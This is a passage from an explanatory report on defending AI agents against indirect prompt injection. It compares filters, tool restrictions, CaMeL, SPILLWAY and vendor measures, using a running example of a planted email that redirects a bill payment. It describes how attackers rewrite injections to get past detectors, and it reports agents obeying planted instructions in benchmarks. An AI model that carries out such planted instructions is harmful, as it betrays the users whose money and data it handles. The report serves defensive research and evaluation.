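Attackers can use the result of each attempt to improve the next, even if they learn only whether it succeeded or failed. Ma and colleagues point out that a thief who redirects payments can count the ones that arrive, so hiding the detector's scores does not remove all the feedback.

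More feedback doesn't always help the attacker. When Ma and colleagues told the attacking model why each attempt had failed and how PIGuard had scored it, AutoDojo's success rate fell from 28.0 to 23.4 percent. The model had begun to write texts that passed the filter but no longer got the agent to carry out the attack. A filter can therefore make attacks harder to write even when it can't prevent them.

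### What repeated attempts do

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that stops half of the attempts that would have worked lowers the success rate to 0.5 percent and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts to 39 percent. That chance is back to 63 percent after 200 attempts, so in this model halving the success rate doubles the number of attempts the attacker needs.

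Real attempts are not independent. The next table compares measured rates with the formula's predictions, in percent. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rest are Anthropic's results, as quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The two sets may not use the same attacks, so comparing them is unreliable.

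| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 15 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 15 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 15 | 20.0 | 37.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 10 | 33.6 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 100 | 63.0 | 99.2 |

The formula overestimates the attacker's chances every time, and the error grows with the number of attempts, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. If a model never fails in half of the situations and fails 2 percent of the time in the rest, its average failure rate is 1 percent. But 100 attempts at one randomly chosen situation have only about a 43 percent chance of succeeding at least once, because repeated attempts never work in half of the situations.

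An attacker who makes 100 attempts against Opus 4.5 will still probably succeed, even though the success rate for a single attempt looks tolerable. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards, so the agent's setting made more difference than the safeguards did.

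### Costs, alarms and newer models

Nasr and colleagues chose to test whether an attacker with large resources could break each defence. They did not set out to measure the effort required, but their data give some idea of it. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the filters raised the median number of attempts before the first success from 13 to between 20 and 46. Those extra attempts are a small obstacle for a program but a larger one for someone who rewrites emails by hand.

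The results for human attackers are mixed. In one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode, MELON cut the success rate of people's submissions from 11.1 to 0.4 percent. In another, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate was 9.3 percent without a filter and 23.8 percent with Prompt Guard 2. The filter is very unlikely to have helped the attackers, so participants may have practised on the undefended version first. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, as a limited part of a wider defence.

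A filter can also expose an attacker. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of triggering an alarm, and the operator blocks the sender after the first alarm. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20), or about 5 percent, even if they planned unlimited attempts. Limiting how many messages a sender can get to the agent has a similar effect.

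This protection fails if the attacker can return under another name. If the filter raises many false alarms, the operator will block honest senders. The protection also depends on the attacker practising on the agent under attack. The replays by Dziemian and colleagues show that texts developed on one model often work on another, so the defender may see only the last attempt.

Retraining a detector on new attacks also affects how well it holds up against an adaptive attacker. Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers became more robust when they were trained on attacks optimised against them during training, but only against that kind of attack. Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker can then adapt to the retrained detector, so the attacker always moves last. In practice, who moves last depends on how quickly each side adapts. If a developer updates the detector every week, an attacker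 has to find a text that works and use it before the next update.

The most alarming figures come from older or smaller models, which is the strongest reason to doubt them. In AutoDojo, attacks on an undefended agent succeeded 52.4 percent of the time with GPT-4o mini, 8.7 percent with GPT-5.4 mini and 1.8 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5. When so few attacks succeed, a filter has little left to stop, but it still discards as much useful text as it would with a weaker model. On Haiku, PIGuard reduced attack success from 1.8 to 0.8 percent and lowered benign utility from 70.2 to 47.4 percent.

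Larger models also differ widely in how often attacks on them succeed. According to figures that Schneier quotes, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, 2.6 percent against Mythos 5, 16.5 percent against Muse Spark, 30.4 percent against GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9 percent against GPT-5.6 Luna. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's tests of browser agents. The choice of model can therefore matter more than the choice of filter.

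Willison (2026) describes an informal test with a similar result. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an OpenClaw assistant running on Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant had standing instructions never to disclose credentials in response to an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded.

If those attempts were independent and equally skilled, the result would make a success rate above 0.05 percent per attempt unlikely. They were probably neither, and a more capable attacker might have done better. Willison is impressed by the progress in training but still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

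### Attacks in the wild

Reports from 2026 show that criminals are interested in the same targets as researchers. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents in this way. Such tools can reduce the effort each attacker needs, because many attackers can reuse one person's work on getting past a filter.

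*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October, Barracuda, another security company, described phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and an AI assistant. Even if the assistant ignores the planted instruction, the user may still believe the message.

These discoveries show that people are attempting prompt injection, but not whether any agent obeyed the planted text. Not all planted texts are attempts at theft. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages. Their aims included disrupting AI systems, improving someone's reputation, protecting a site's content from AI and detecting bots.

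That is roughly one page in 100,000, a tenth of the rate assumed in the earlier false-alarm example, so an even smaller share of a detector's alarms would be real. Attacks are harder to filter in a mailbox that an attacker has singled out, because that attacker is the most likely to keep rewriting the text until it works.

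## What can tool restrictions stop that filters miss?

An attacker who keeps rewriting an email will probably get some version of it past the filters. Tool restrictions are designed for when this has happened and the agent tries to do what the email says, such as pay a stranger. Ordinary code outside the model decides which calls take effect, so persuading the model is not enough. This follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the powers its task requires.

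Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the week's emails, and one email from a stranger tells the agent to send £900. If the agent has no payment tool, it can't make the payment, even if the email is worded well enough to get past the filters. Developers can't remove the payment tool when the user wants the agent to pay an electricity bill, but they can restrict its use, for example by checking the account number the money is going to. Finer restrictions like this let the agent do more, but someone has to write more precise rules.

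### Removing tools before the agent reads

AgentDojo includes a simple restriction called the tool filter. Before the agent starts work, a language model reads the user's request and lists the tools the task requires, and the application removes all the others. The list is complete before the agent reads any text from third parties, so an injection can't add to it.

In tests reported in *ToolFence*, the tool filter cut the attack success rate on Qwen3-Max from 21.2 to 1.5 percent, but benign utility also fell, from 66.3 to 48.3 percent. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, blame the filter's coarseness. The filter ignores the arguments of a tool call, so it either blocks a tool completely or allows every use of it. If it allows the payment tool so that the agent can pay the £84, the agent can also use it to send £900.

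*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a guarantee for a similar restriction, a "fence" that withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. In one example, Alice's agent looks up her private account number, reads an email and shows her a summary. The agent can also fetch web pages, and an instruction in the email makes it fetch an address that contains the account number. If the agent loses the fetching tool when it reads the email, the model can still attempt the call, but the attempt sends nothing.

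To define security, Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if, whenever an injection reveals a difference in the user's data, some input to the imaginary agent would reveal it too. This definition allows for useful disclosures. If Alice wants her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar doesn't count as a breach, because a genuine request would obtain it too.

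Under Dongol's theorem, an agent is secure in this sense if, by its first untrusted read, it permanently loses every tool an injection could call. A computer has checked the proof. The theorem holds for any planted text, provided that the agent's plan is fixed in advance, each injection triggers a single call, and when the model obeys doesn't depend on secrets or on the restrictions' responses. If the agent reads the email before giving up its sending tool, an injection could call that tool in the meantime. Waiting until just before the agent looks up private data is also too late, because its memory may already contain secrets.

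The theorem covers leaks but not unauthorised payments. An agent barred from calling any tool would count as secure, so developers have to measure utility separately.

### Read-only access and narrow credentials

An administrator can also limit what the agent's account can do. A bank could issue a credential that lets the agent view transactions but not make payments, and a mail server could let it read messages but not send them. The administrator sets these limits once for all tasks. The bank or mail server enforces them, so they hold even if the agent's own software fails.

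OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not by itself establish which actions are authorised. A credential that permits payments shows the bank that the agent may pay, but not that the user wanted to pay £84 to the electricity company. A narrower credential could at least limit payments to saved payees. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly recommend that a furniture shop's software prevent its chatbot from reaching any other customer's data during a customer's session, because the chatbot might otherwise cancel or return another customer's order.

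Read-only access stops an agent from making payments but not necessarily from leaking data. Fetching a web page changes nothing in the user's accounts, but the request could still leak their account number. A developer who wants to prevent leaks should treat any tool that contacts an outside server as a way of sending data.

### Rules on arguments and recipients

Progent leaves the payment tool available but checks its arguments. Its policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool under stated conditions, such as a particular recipient. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any untrusted text. On AgentDojo, this policy alone reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 2.5 percent.

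Some tasks reveal what they require only as the agent works, so a model can propose a new policy after a tool returns its result. That model may have read the attacker's text. Ordinary code therefore compares the proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the new policy takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change adds a permission and needs approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that adversarial text in a tool result could lead the model to relax the policy. The comparison catches such a proposal, but the person or program that approves changes can still accept it.

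To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed permission. Only 1.0 percent of AgentDojo attacks succeeded, and none did when a person reviewed the first policy and every added permission. Only 6 percent of updates needed approval. The low rate with automatic approval is encouraging, but it depends on the policy-writing model resisting the attacks, because automatic approval lets every proposed permission through.

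A change that only tightens the policy can also do harm. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the agent looks up the user's name on Slack, and the policy then allows messages only to that name. Suppose the first policy for the electricity bill allows payments to any account, and the model then limits them to the stranger's account number, which it took from the email. This change would only remove permissions, so it would take effect without approval. The agent could then pay the stranger but not the electricity company.

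*ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) involves the user earlier. A model turns the user's request into rules for files, network addresses and commands, which the user can correct before the agent calls any tool. An organisation can add permanent rules that the user's rules can't override. If a call is neither clearly allowed nor clearly forbidden, the user decides.

The five undefended models already resisted at least 95.9 percent of the AgentDojo attacks, which left little for ClawGuard to stop. Malicious skill files were harder to resist, and ClawGuard raised the average share of these attacks prevented from 56.7 to 86.7 percent. Agents kept 87.4 percent of their normal utility when ClawGuard refused every unclear call, and 95.1 percent when it allowed up to three approvals per task. But Zhao and colleagues ran the security tests with every unclear call refused, so they did not measure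 security with approvals allowed.

ToolFence also checks where an argument came from, using rules written in advance by a model that sees only the user's request and trusted tool descriptions. A sensitive argument must match a value from the request or a trusted record, or come from a specified field of a specified tool's output. The rules also limit how often the agent may make a call, which prevents it from repeating a payment. If the task needs a step that the rules omit, a separate model can approve it.

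In an example from *ToolFence*, the user asks the agent to pay the recipient named in a bill file, and a message from elsewhere supplies a different account. The amount and the tool are the same, but the system blocks the payment because the account number did not come from the bill file. In a test on Llama 3.3 70B, removing the argument checks raised the attack success rate from 5.1 to 24.0 percent.

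*ROPE* (2026) describes a system that leaves less to a model's judgement. A fixed, audited table lists the tools that can change something and their sensitive arguments. For each task, a policy specifies which origins, such as the user's prompt, are acceptable for each of these arguments. Code outside the agent labels every tool result with its origin, and no model takes part in checking the calls. Read-only calls always pass, so the agent can look up things that nobody anticipated.

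Origin rules work well when the real and the false account numbers come from different places. In the electricity bill example, both are in the email that the user told the agent to use, so a rule that accepts account numbers from that email would also accept the stranger's. A rule that accepts only saved payees would stop the £900 payment and allow the £84 one if the user has saved the supplier's details.

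### CaMeL and the electricity bill

Edoardo Debenedetti, the lead author of AgentDojo, introduced CaMeL with colleagues in 2025. It decides the agent's steps before anything untrusted arrives and records where each value came from. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that it uses two models. The privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program. For the electricity bill, the program might be:

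```
email = find_email("electricity bill")
bill = extract(email, "amount and account number")
pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

An interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email without showing it to the privileged model, then passes it to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return the details of the bill. If the stranger's text contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the agent doesn't forward it, because the program has no such step and the privileged model, which could have added one, never reads the email.

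The stranger's text may still cause the quarantined model to return £900 and the stranger's account number. The interpreter has recorded that both values came from the email, and it checks them against a security policy before it makes the payment. The policy might refuse an account number from an email unless it matches a saved payee. That policy would block the £900 payment but allow the £84 one if the supplier is a saved payee. If there is no policy for payments, the stranger gets the £900 even though the program ran as planned.

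On its own, CaMeL guarantees only that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan. The developer has to choose the policies that protect the arguments of tool calls. An attacker can still use untrusted data to influence which steps run if the plan contains alternatives, such as paying now or asking the user first. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some dependencies, so a value that depends on untrusted data may stay labelled as trusted.

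Peters-Gill and colleagues set no security policies, so their results measure only the protection from the fixed plan. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. In the attacks that still succeeded, one agent copied text from a tool result into its message to another, and the second agent's privileged model treated the text as part of its user's request. When they made the agents pass such text separately as data, no attack succeeded. Most of the attacks tested probably tried to add a step to the plan, so an attacker who only wanted to change an account number might succeed more often.

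The fixed plan makes an agent less useful. The table shows CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, in percent. The GPT-4o figures come from Bhagwatkar and colleagues, and the others from *ToolFence*.

| Agent | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.0 | 53.6 | 57.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.3 | 43.1 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
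| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 37.1 | 15.5 | 0.0 |

These losses of 23 to 29 points are hard to reconcile with *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Both teams in the table were testing CaMeL against their own defences, but Peters-Gill and colleagues, who built on CaMeL, also found that it lowered the success rate on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

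Much of the loss occurs because the privileged model writes the program before it sees any data. It has to know the format of a tool's output in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to the tool descriptions. It also has to foresee every step. If a tool result shows that the task needs another search, an ordinary agent can run one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it. CaMeL is also slow. In a test on 200 AgentDojo cases, tasks took 13 times as long with CaMeL as with no defence, compared with 1.6 times as long with ToolFence.

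### Choosing which powers to withhold

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for narrower purposes and describe six design patterns that each withhold something from the model.

| Pattern | What the developer withholds | What planted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from fixed actions and never sees their results | None of the model's choices |
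| Plan then execute | The model can't choose new actions after reading untrusted text | The arguments of planned actions |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | The model that has tools never sees untrusted text | What the other model returns |
| Code then execute | The model can't change its program after the program starts | The values the program handles |
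| Context minimisation | The model no longer sees the user's prompt when it writes its answer | The answer, if the text is in the retrieved data |

CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute pattern. Unlike the other patterns, context minimisation protects mainly against malicious text in the user's own prompt, which the user may have unknowingly copied from a website.

The right pattern depends on how much the agent has to learn from untrusted text. Suppose an agent has to collect the month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to include it, but it can't make the agent send other files. This protects less when the answer is an amount to pay, because a malicious file could change £84 to £900 and the answer would still be a valid number.

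Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect a fixed plan to reduce an email assistant's usefulness only slightly, because the choice and order of its actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data. This holds for a request to tell colleagues about a holiday, but less so for AgentDyn's tasks, which depend on helpful instructions in what the agent reads.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends a simpler test. Under this test, as reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. Meta's example is an assistant that has all three, because it reads new emails from various senders, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of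 Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with human approval.

The bill-paying agent has all three properties because it reads strangers' emails, has access to a bank account and can move money. The developer could remove its ability to pay and have it prepare a payment for the user to send. Meta's rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but its third property includes changing state, so it covers theft of money as well as data.

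The rule is easy to apply but imprecise. The diagram on Conffab's page labels every combination of two properties as safe, but the rule as worded is meant only to avoid the most serious consequences. An agent that reads untrusted web pages and can post messages could still publish whatever an attacker wants under the user's name, even if it has no private data.

### Asking the user

When no rule can determine whether a payment is right, the application can ask the user to approve or reject the call before it runs. The protection then depends on what the application shows the user and whether the user can judge it.

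Dongol shows why approving a tool is weaker than approving an exact call. Suppose Alice approves a reply to an email, and her approval lets the agent use its sending tool once. If the agent obeys a planted instruction first, it can use that approval to send private data instead of her reply. If she approves the exact recipient and text, the agent can send only that message. An attacker who can time the agent's replies may still learn whether the private data matched the approved text, but this reveals far less.

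Before the agent pays the electricity bill, the application should therefore ask the user to approve the specific amount and account, not just whether the agent may make a payment. The user would probably notice if the amount were £900. If the stranger asked for £84 to be sent to a different account, the user would have to check the account number against an earlier bill.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. They think reviewing an email takes little effort on a desktop computer but could be much harder through a voice assistant. Even an attentive user can miss data hidden in a draft as invisible characters. *ToolFence* cites evidence that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, so users may give little scrutiny to calls if an application asks them to approve every one. If rules decide the routine calls, users have fewer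 prompts to review and can give each one more attention.

### Attacks that stay within the rules

An attacker can cause harm without making the agent do anything forbidden. In another of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, the user asks an assistant to email the day's schedule to their boss. A fixed plan ensures that the email goes to the right person, but text planted in a calendar entry can change the email's contents. If the boss acts on a false message from a trusted colleague, the attacker may not need the agent to use any other tool.

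Attacks that alter an agent's judgement can also get past tool restrictions. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the skill-file attacks that still worked against ClawGuard changed the standards the agent applied. For example, one made a website review favour certain companies. The agent made no suspicious tool call, so the rules had nothing to block. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that persuade an agent to prefer the attacker's product among options the user would accept.

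Rules can also be wrong from the start. Some attacks on Progent succeeded because the model that wrote the policy allowed the attacker's tools, which had names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. ToolFence failed in a few tests in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Checking the number's origin could not reveal the problem, because it came from the user, the most trusted source.

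Long tasks give an attacker more opportunities. On AgentLAB, a benchmark in which planted text is spread over many records, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate on Qwen3-Max from 76.3 to 29.4 percent. An attacker can still make a harmful action look like a necessary step in the user's task, and the model that reviews missing permissions may then grant too broad a permission.

Refusing all new permissions would stop that, but many tasks can't be planned completely in advance. In a ToolFence test on Llama 3.3 70B, removing the system's ability to add permissions reduced utility under attack from 44.3 to 35.8 percent, below the 40.1 percent of an undefended agent. The hardest case is still a request like "pay whatever the email says", because a rule written from the request alone can't specify the right account.

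## How are sanitisation, guardrails and tool restrictions combined?

Every defence described so far lets some attacks through, so developers usually combine several. A second defence adds little if it misses the same attacks as the first.

Suppose the stranger's email has to get past three filters, each of which misses 10 percent of injections. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent. If all three miss the same texts, the share is still 10 percent, and the second and third filters have added only delay. In general,

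share missed by all three = m₁ × m₂ × m₃,

where m₁ is the first filter's miss rate, m₂ is the second filter's miss rate on texts that got past the first, and m₃ is the third filter's miss rate on texts that got past both. Developers seldom know m₂ or m₃, because most published tests measure each filter on its own. If the second and third filters each miss 80 percent of the injections that reach them, the three together miss 6.4 percent, which is 64 times the figure for independent errors.

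Two injection detectors will probably have a high m₂ because they tend to learn from similar attacks. A polite notice that £900 is due, for example, may look harmless to both. An attacker who adapts raises m₂ further by keeping only the texts that pass. A rule that allows payments only to saved payees fails for different reasons. Rewording the notice does not add the attacker's account to the saved payees, so fooling the detector does not help the attacker get past the rule.

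The drawbacks of each layer also add up. Three detectors that each flag 1 percent of harmless texts can together flag up to 3 percent. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues added their Minimizer to a Sanitizer that already stopped every attack, it only lowered utility.

### How SPILLWAY divides the work

*SPILLWAY*, published in November 2026, describes a system that combines all three kinds of defence. The system has a sanitiser for incoming text, a check on where each action may go, and a language model that can overturn some of the check's refusals. It also includes the fixed rule against changed account numbers mentioned earlier.

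The check uses the field structure of tool results, which an application normally discards when it flattens them into text for the model. A mail tool, for example, returns an email as a record with the sender's address in one field and the body in another. Before the record is flattened, SPILLWAY builds an index of values from the fields that identify people, accounts or places, such as an email's sender or a past payment's recipient. It leaves out free text, such as the body of an email.

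Let T be the set of targets that the user's request names, I the index, and F the set of values that appear in free text from tools. The basic check allows a call if every target x in it satisfies

x ∈ T or (x ∈ I and x ∉ F).

The check therefore allows a reply to the sender of an email, because the sender's address is in the index, but blocks a message to an address that appears only in the email's body. A few fixed rules allow other targets, such as the contact details of someone the user named. Only results from read-only tools enter the index, so the agent cannot make an address acceptable by first writing it somewhere. The check is stricter about access to a workspace or channel, and refuses any new member whose name comes only from tool output.

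The sanitiser also consists of fixed rules. It deletes forged chat turns, text that addresses the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's account has changed. It records the instructions it deletes, and the rest of the system uses this record later.

A check this strict also blocks legitimate work, such as sending a report to an address given in the minutes of a meeting. SPILLWAY therefore passes some refused calls to a judge, the open model Gemma-4-31B. It asks the judge whether the user's task implies this recipient, and whether the user asked for this action with this content. The call is allowed only if both answers are yes, and a missing answer counts as no. If the target appears in text that the sanitiser deleted as an instruction, SPILLWAY doesn't consult the judge.

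This order limits the damage from a judge model that is easily fooled. Whichever model a developer chooses, the only calls that can go through are those the fixed rules allow and the refused calls that qualify for review.

The judge still matters in the electricity bill case. The supplier's account number is in the body of the email, so the basic check refuses both the genuine £84 payment and the £900 one. If the sanitiser has deleted the stranger's request, the judge can't approve the £900 payment, but it may still allow the £84 one. If the sanitiser's rules miss the request, the judge may have to rule on both payments from the user's task and the proposed call, and "pay the bill" doesn't specify which account is right.

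### Comparison with other defences

The main test in *SPILLWAY* used AgentDojo's standard attack on three models (GPT-4o mini, Qwen3-Coder-30B and Qwen3-8B) in each of AgentDojo's four settings, for a total of 12 combinations. The table gives average percentages over the 12 combinations and the number of combinations in which at least one attack succeeded. DRIFT checks each tool call against a plan.

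| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate | Combinations with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 41.7 | 30.5 | 12 |
| SPILLWAY | 52.2 | 47.4 | 0.0 | 0 |
| ROPE | 39.5 | 34.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| DRIFT | 46.0 | 45.3 | 1.6 | 7 |
| Progent | 43.7 | 37.1 | 3.1 | 11 |
| Protect AI | 33.2 | 23.0 | 6.0 | 10 |
| MELON | 52.6 | 31.4 | 9.4 | 10 |
| Spotlighting | 52.8 | 40.3 | 28.3 | 12 |

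An attack counts as a success here only if it sends something to a target the user never named. This definition excludes some attacks that alter content, but SPILLWAY also scored zero under AgentDojo's broader definition, so the narrower one does not explain its score.

SPILLWAY increased utility under attack on only one of the three models, GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. Utility on that model rose from 41.8 percent without a defence to 61.2 percent with SPILLWAY. It fell slightly on the other two, from 46.2 to 45.2 percent on Qwen3-Coder-30B and from 37.1 to 35.9 percent on Qwen3-8B.

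The comparison also disadvantages some of the other defences. Progent needs a model to write its policy, and ROPE needs one to decide which sources a task may draw on. In this test, the agent's own small model did both jobs. *SPILLWAY* includes a fairer comparison with ROPE, on GPT-4o mini in seven settings from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. ROPE's average utility under attack was 36.1 percent when GPT-4o mini chose the sources and 46.8 percent when Claude Opus 4.8 did, which closed more than half of the gap to SPILLWAY's 54.2 percent. Attacks still succeeded against ROPE in three of the seven settings, at rates of up to 4.8 percent, and against SPILLWAY in none.

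SPILLWAY is also fast, because two of its three parts don't call a model. On ordinary Slack and office tasks with Qwen3-8B, its running time was within half a second of an undefended agent's, while MELON added 4.9 and 7.9 seconds and DRIFT added about ten. But the developer must declare in advance which tools can change something and which of their arguments are targets, and SPILLWAY needed extra declarations for AgentDyn's tools.

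### What each part contributes

The SPILLWAY paper also tests the system's parts separately on Qwen3-8B. With only the target check, no attack succeeded in any of the four settings. But the agent did worse on the user's tasks, because an agent that has read an injection keeps proposing the attacker's calls, and refusing them doesn't return it to the user's work.

Adding the sanitiser to the check raised utility under attack by 10.5 points on Slack tasks and 10.0 points on travel tasks. An agent that never reads the injected instruction does not try to carry it out. Combining different kinds of defence helps most in arrangements like this, where the check would still refuse the call and prevent a theft if the sanitiser missed an injection.

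The judge did less well. When the designers added the judge to the check without the sanitiser, utility on banking tasks rose by 4.2 points, but the judge approved a payment to the attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill. It also approved an attacker's address as a participant in a meeting. When the sanitiser was used, it deleted the text containing the attacker's account, so the judge never had to decide whether to approve the payment.

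The judge also adds little when the sanitiser is already in place. Average utility under attack was 35.4 percent with the check and sanitiser and 35.9 percent with all three parts. With the judge, utility was 5.6 points higher on banking tasks and 3.0 points lower on office tasks, but differences of that size could be noise. A judge may be more useful on AgentDyn, where many tasks send something to a recipient the agent has to look up, but this comparison covered only AgentDojo. A developer whose users mostly name their recipients could reasonably leave the judge out.

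### What zero successes can mean

A defence with a small but real failure rate can get through a test without failing. If the true attack success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no successes in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The smallest of the 12 combinations in the SPILLWAY test has 105 trials, so the upper bound on its attack success rate is 2.8 percent. An attacker who succeeds in one attempt out of 40 on average would have about a 7 percent chance of failing all 105 times. Over all 2,847 trials, the upper bound is 0.1 percent.

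Both bounds are probably too optimistic because the trials are not independent. For example, the 560 office trials for each model combine 40 user tasks with only 14 attacker goals. The bounds also apply only to attacks like those tested, and all these trials used the same standard template. One of the sanitiser's rules looks for exactly that template, so the test shows little about how well the sanitiser handles other wording. The target check doesn't depend on the template, so its result of zero is stronger evidence.

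*SPILLWAY* also reports results on attacks from three other sources. None of the 665 forged chat templates from ChatInject succeeded. Four of 389 attacks from AutoDojo succeeded at first, and none did after the designers wrote new rules for addresses and changed payees, using four of the cases as examples. Of 144 banking attacks that they had set aside, two (1.4 percent) succeeded. Attacks from PISmith succeeded 0.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 56.8 percent against the undefended agent, though the defended agent completed only 26.3 percent of its tasks. With DRIFT, 6.4 percent of the PISmith attacks succeeded and the agent completed 42.8 percent of its tasks.

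In all three cases, the attacks replayed texts written for other targets. An attacker who revised each text against SPILLWAY would be a harder test. The basic check should still hold, because rewording an email does not move an account number from its body into an identity field. The judge and the rules for indirectly named recipients are less certain to hold, and *SPILLWAY* names both as subjects for adaptive testing.

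The check also depends on trustworthy identity fields. An attacker who sends an email from their own address effectively controls the sender field. The designers tried this in 126 cases, but the undefended agent carried out the attack in only one. The check refused that call because the address also appeared in the body, though one case is too few to show whether the check reliably stops such attacks. The threat model excludes dishonest tool suppliers, who could put any value in any field.

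Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only where an action goes. It doesn't cover false statements in a message to the right person, a false answer to the user, or the amount of a payment. If the user's request names the electricity company's account, the target check allows a payment of £900 to that account just as it allows one of £84.

### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

AI companies combine the same kinds of layers in their own agents, but they rely first on training the model to resist. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refuses in most of the attacks that OpenAI knows of. Attackers usually try to make the assistant send a secret from the conversation to a third party.

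A second mechanism, Safe Url, is for cases where the model follows an injected instruction. It checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, and if so, either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. It also covers the pages that OpenAI's browser Atlas visits and the searches that Deep Research makes. Small applications that the agent builds run in an isolated environment that detects unexpected communication. Safe Url only addresses leaks, so it would not by itself stop a payment of £900.

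OpenAI puts little trust in input filters. It argues that the most effective attacks now resemble con artists' tricks, and that recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps refunds because it expects some customers to deceive the worker. In one attack outside researchers reported in 2025, an email written as routine office correspondence worked half the time when paired with a particular user request. OpenAI gives no overall figure for how many attacks get past all its layers.

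OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trains by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses before criminals do. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* explains that whenever the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and uses the records to improve monitoring and the other defences around the model. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that the company still thinks such attacks may never be fully solved.

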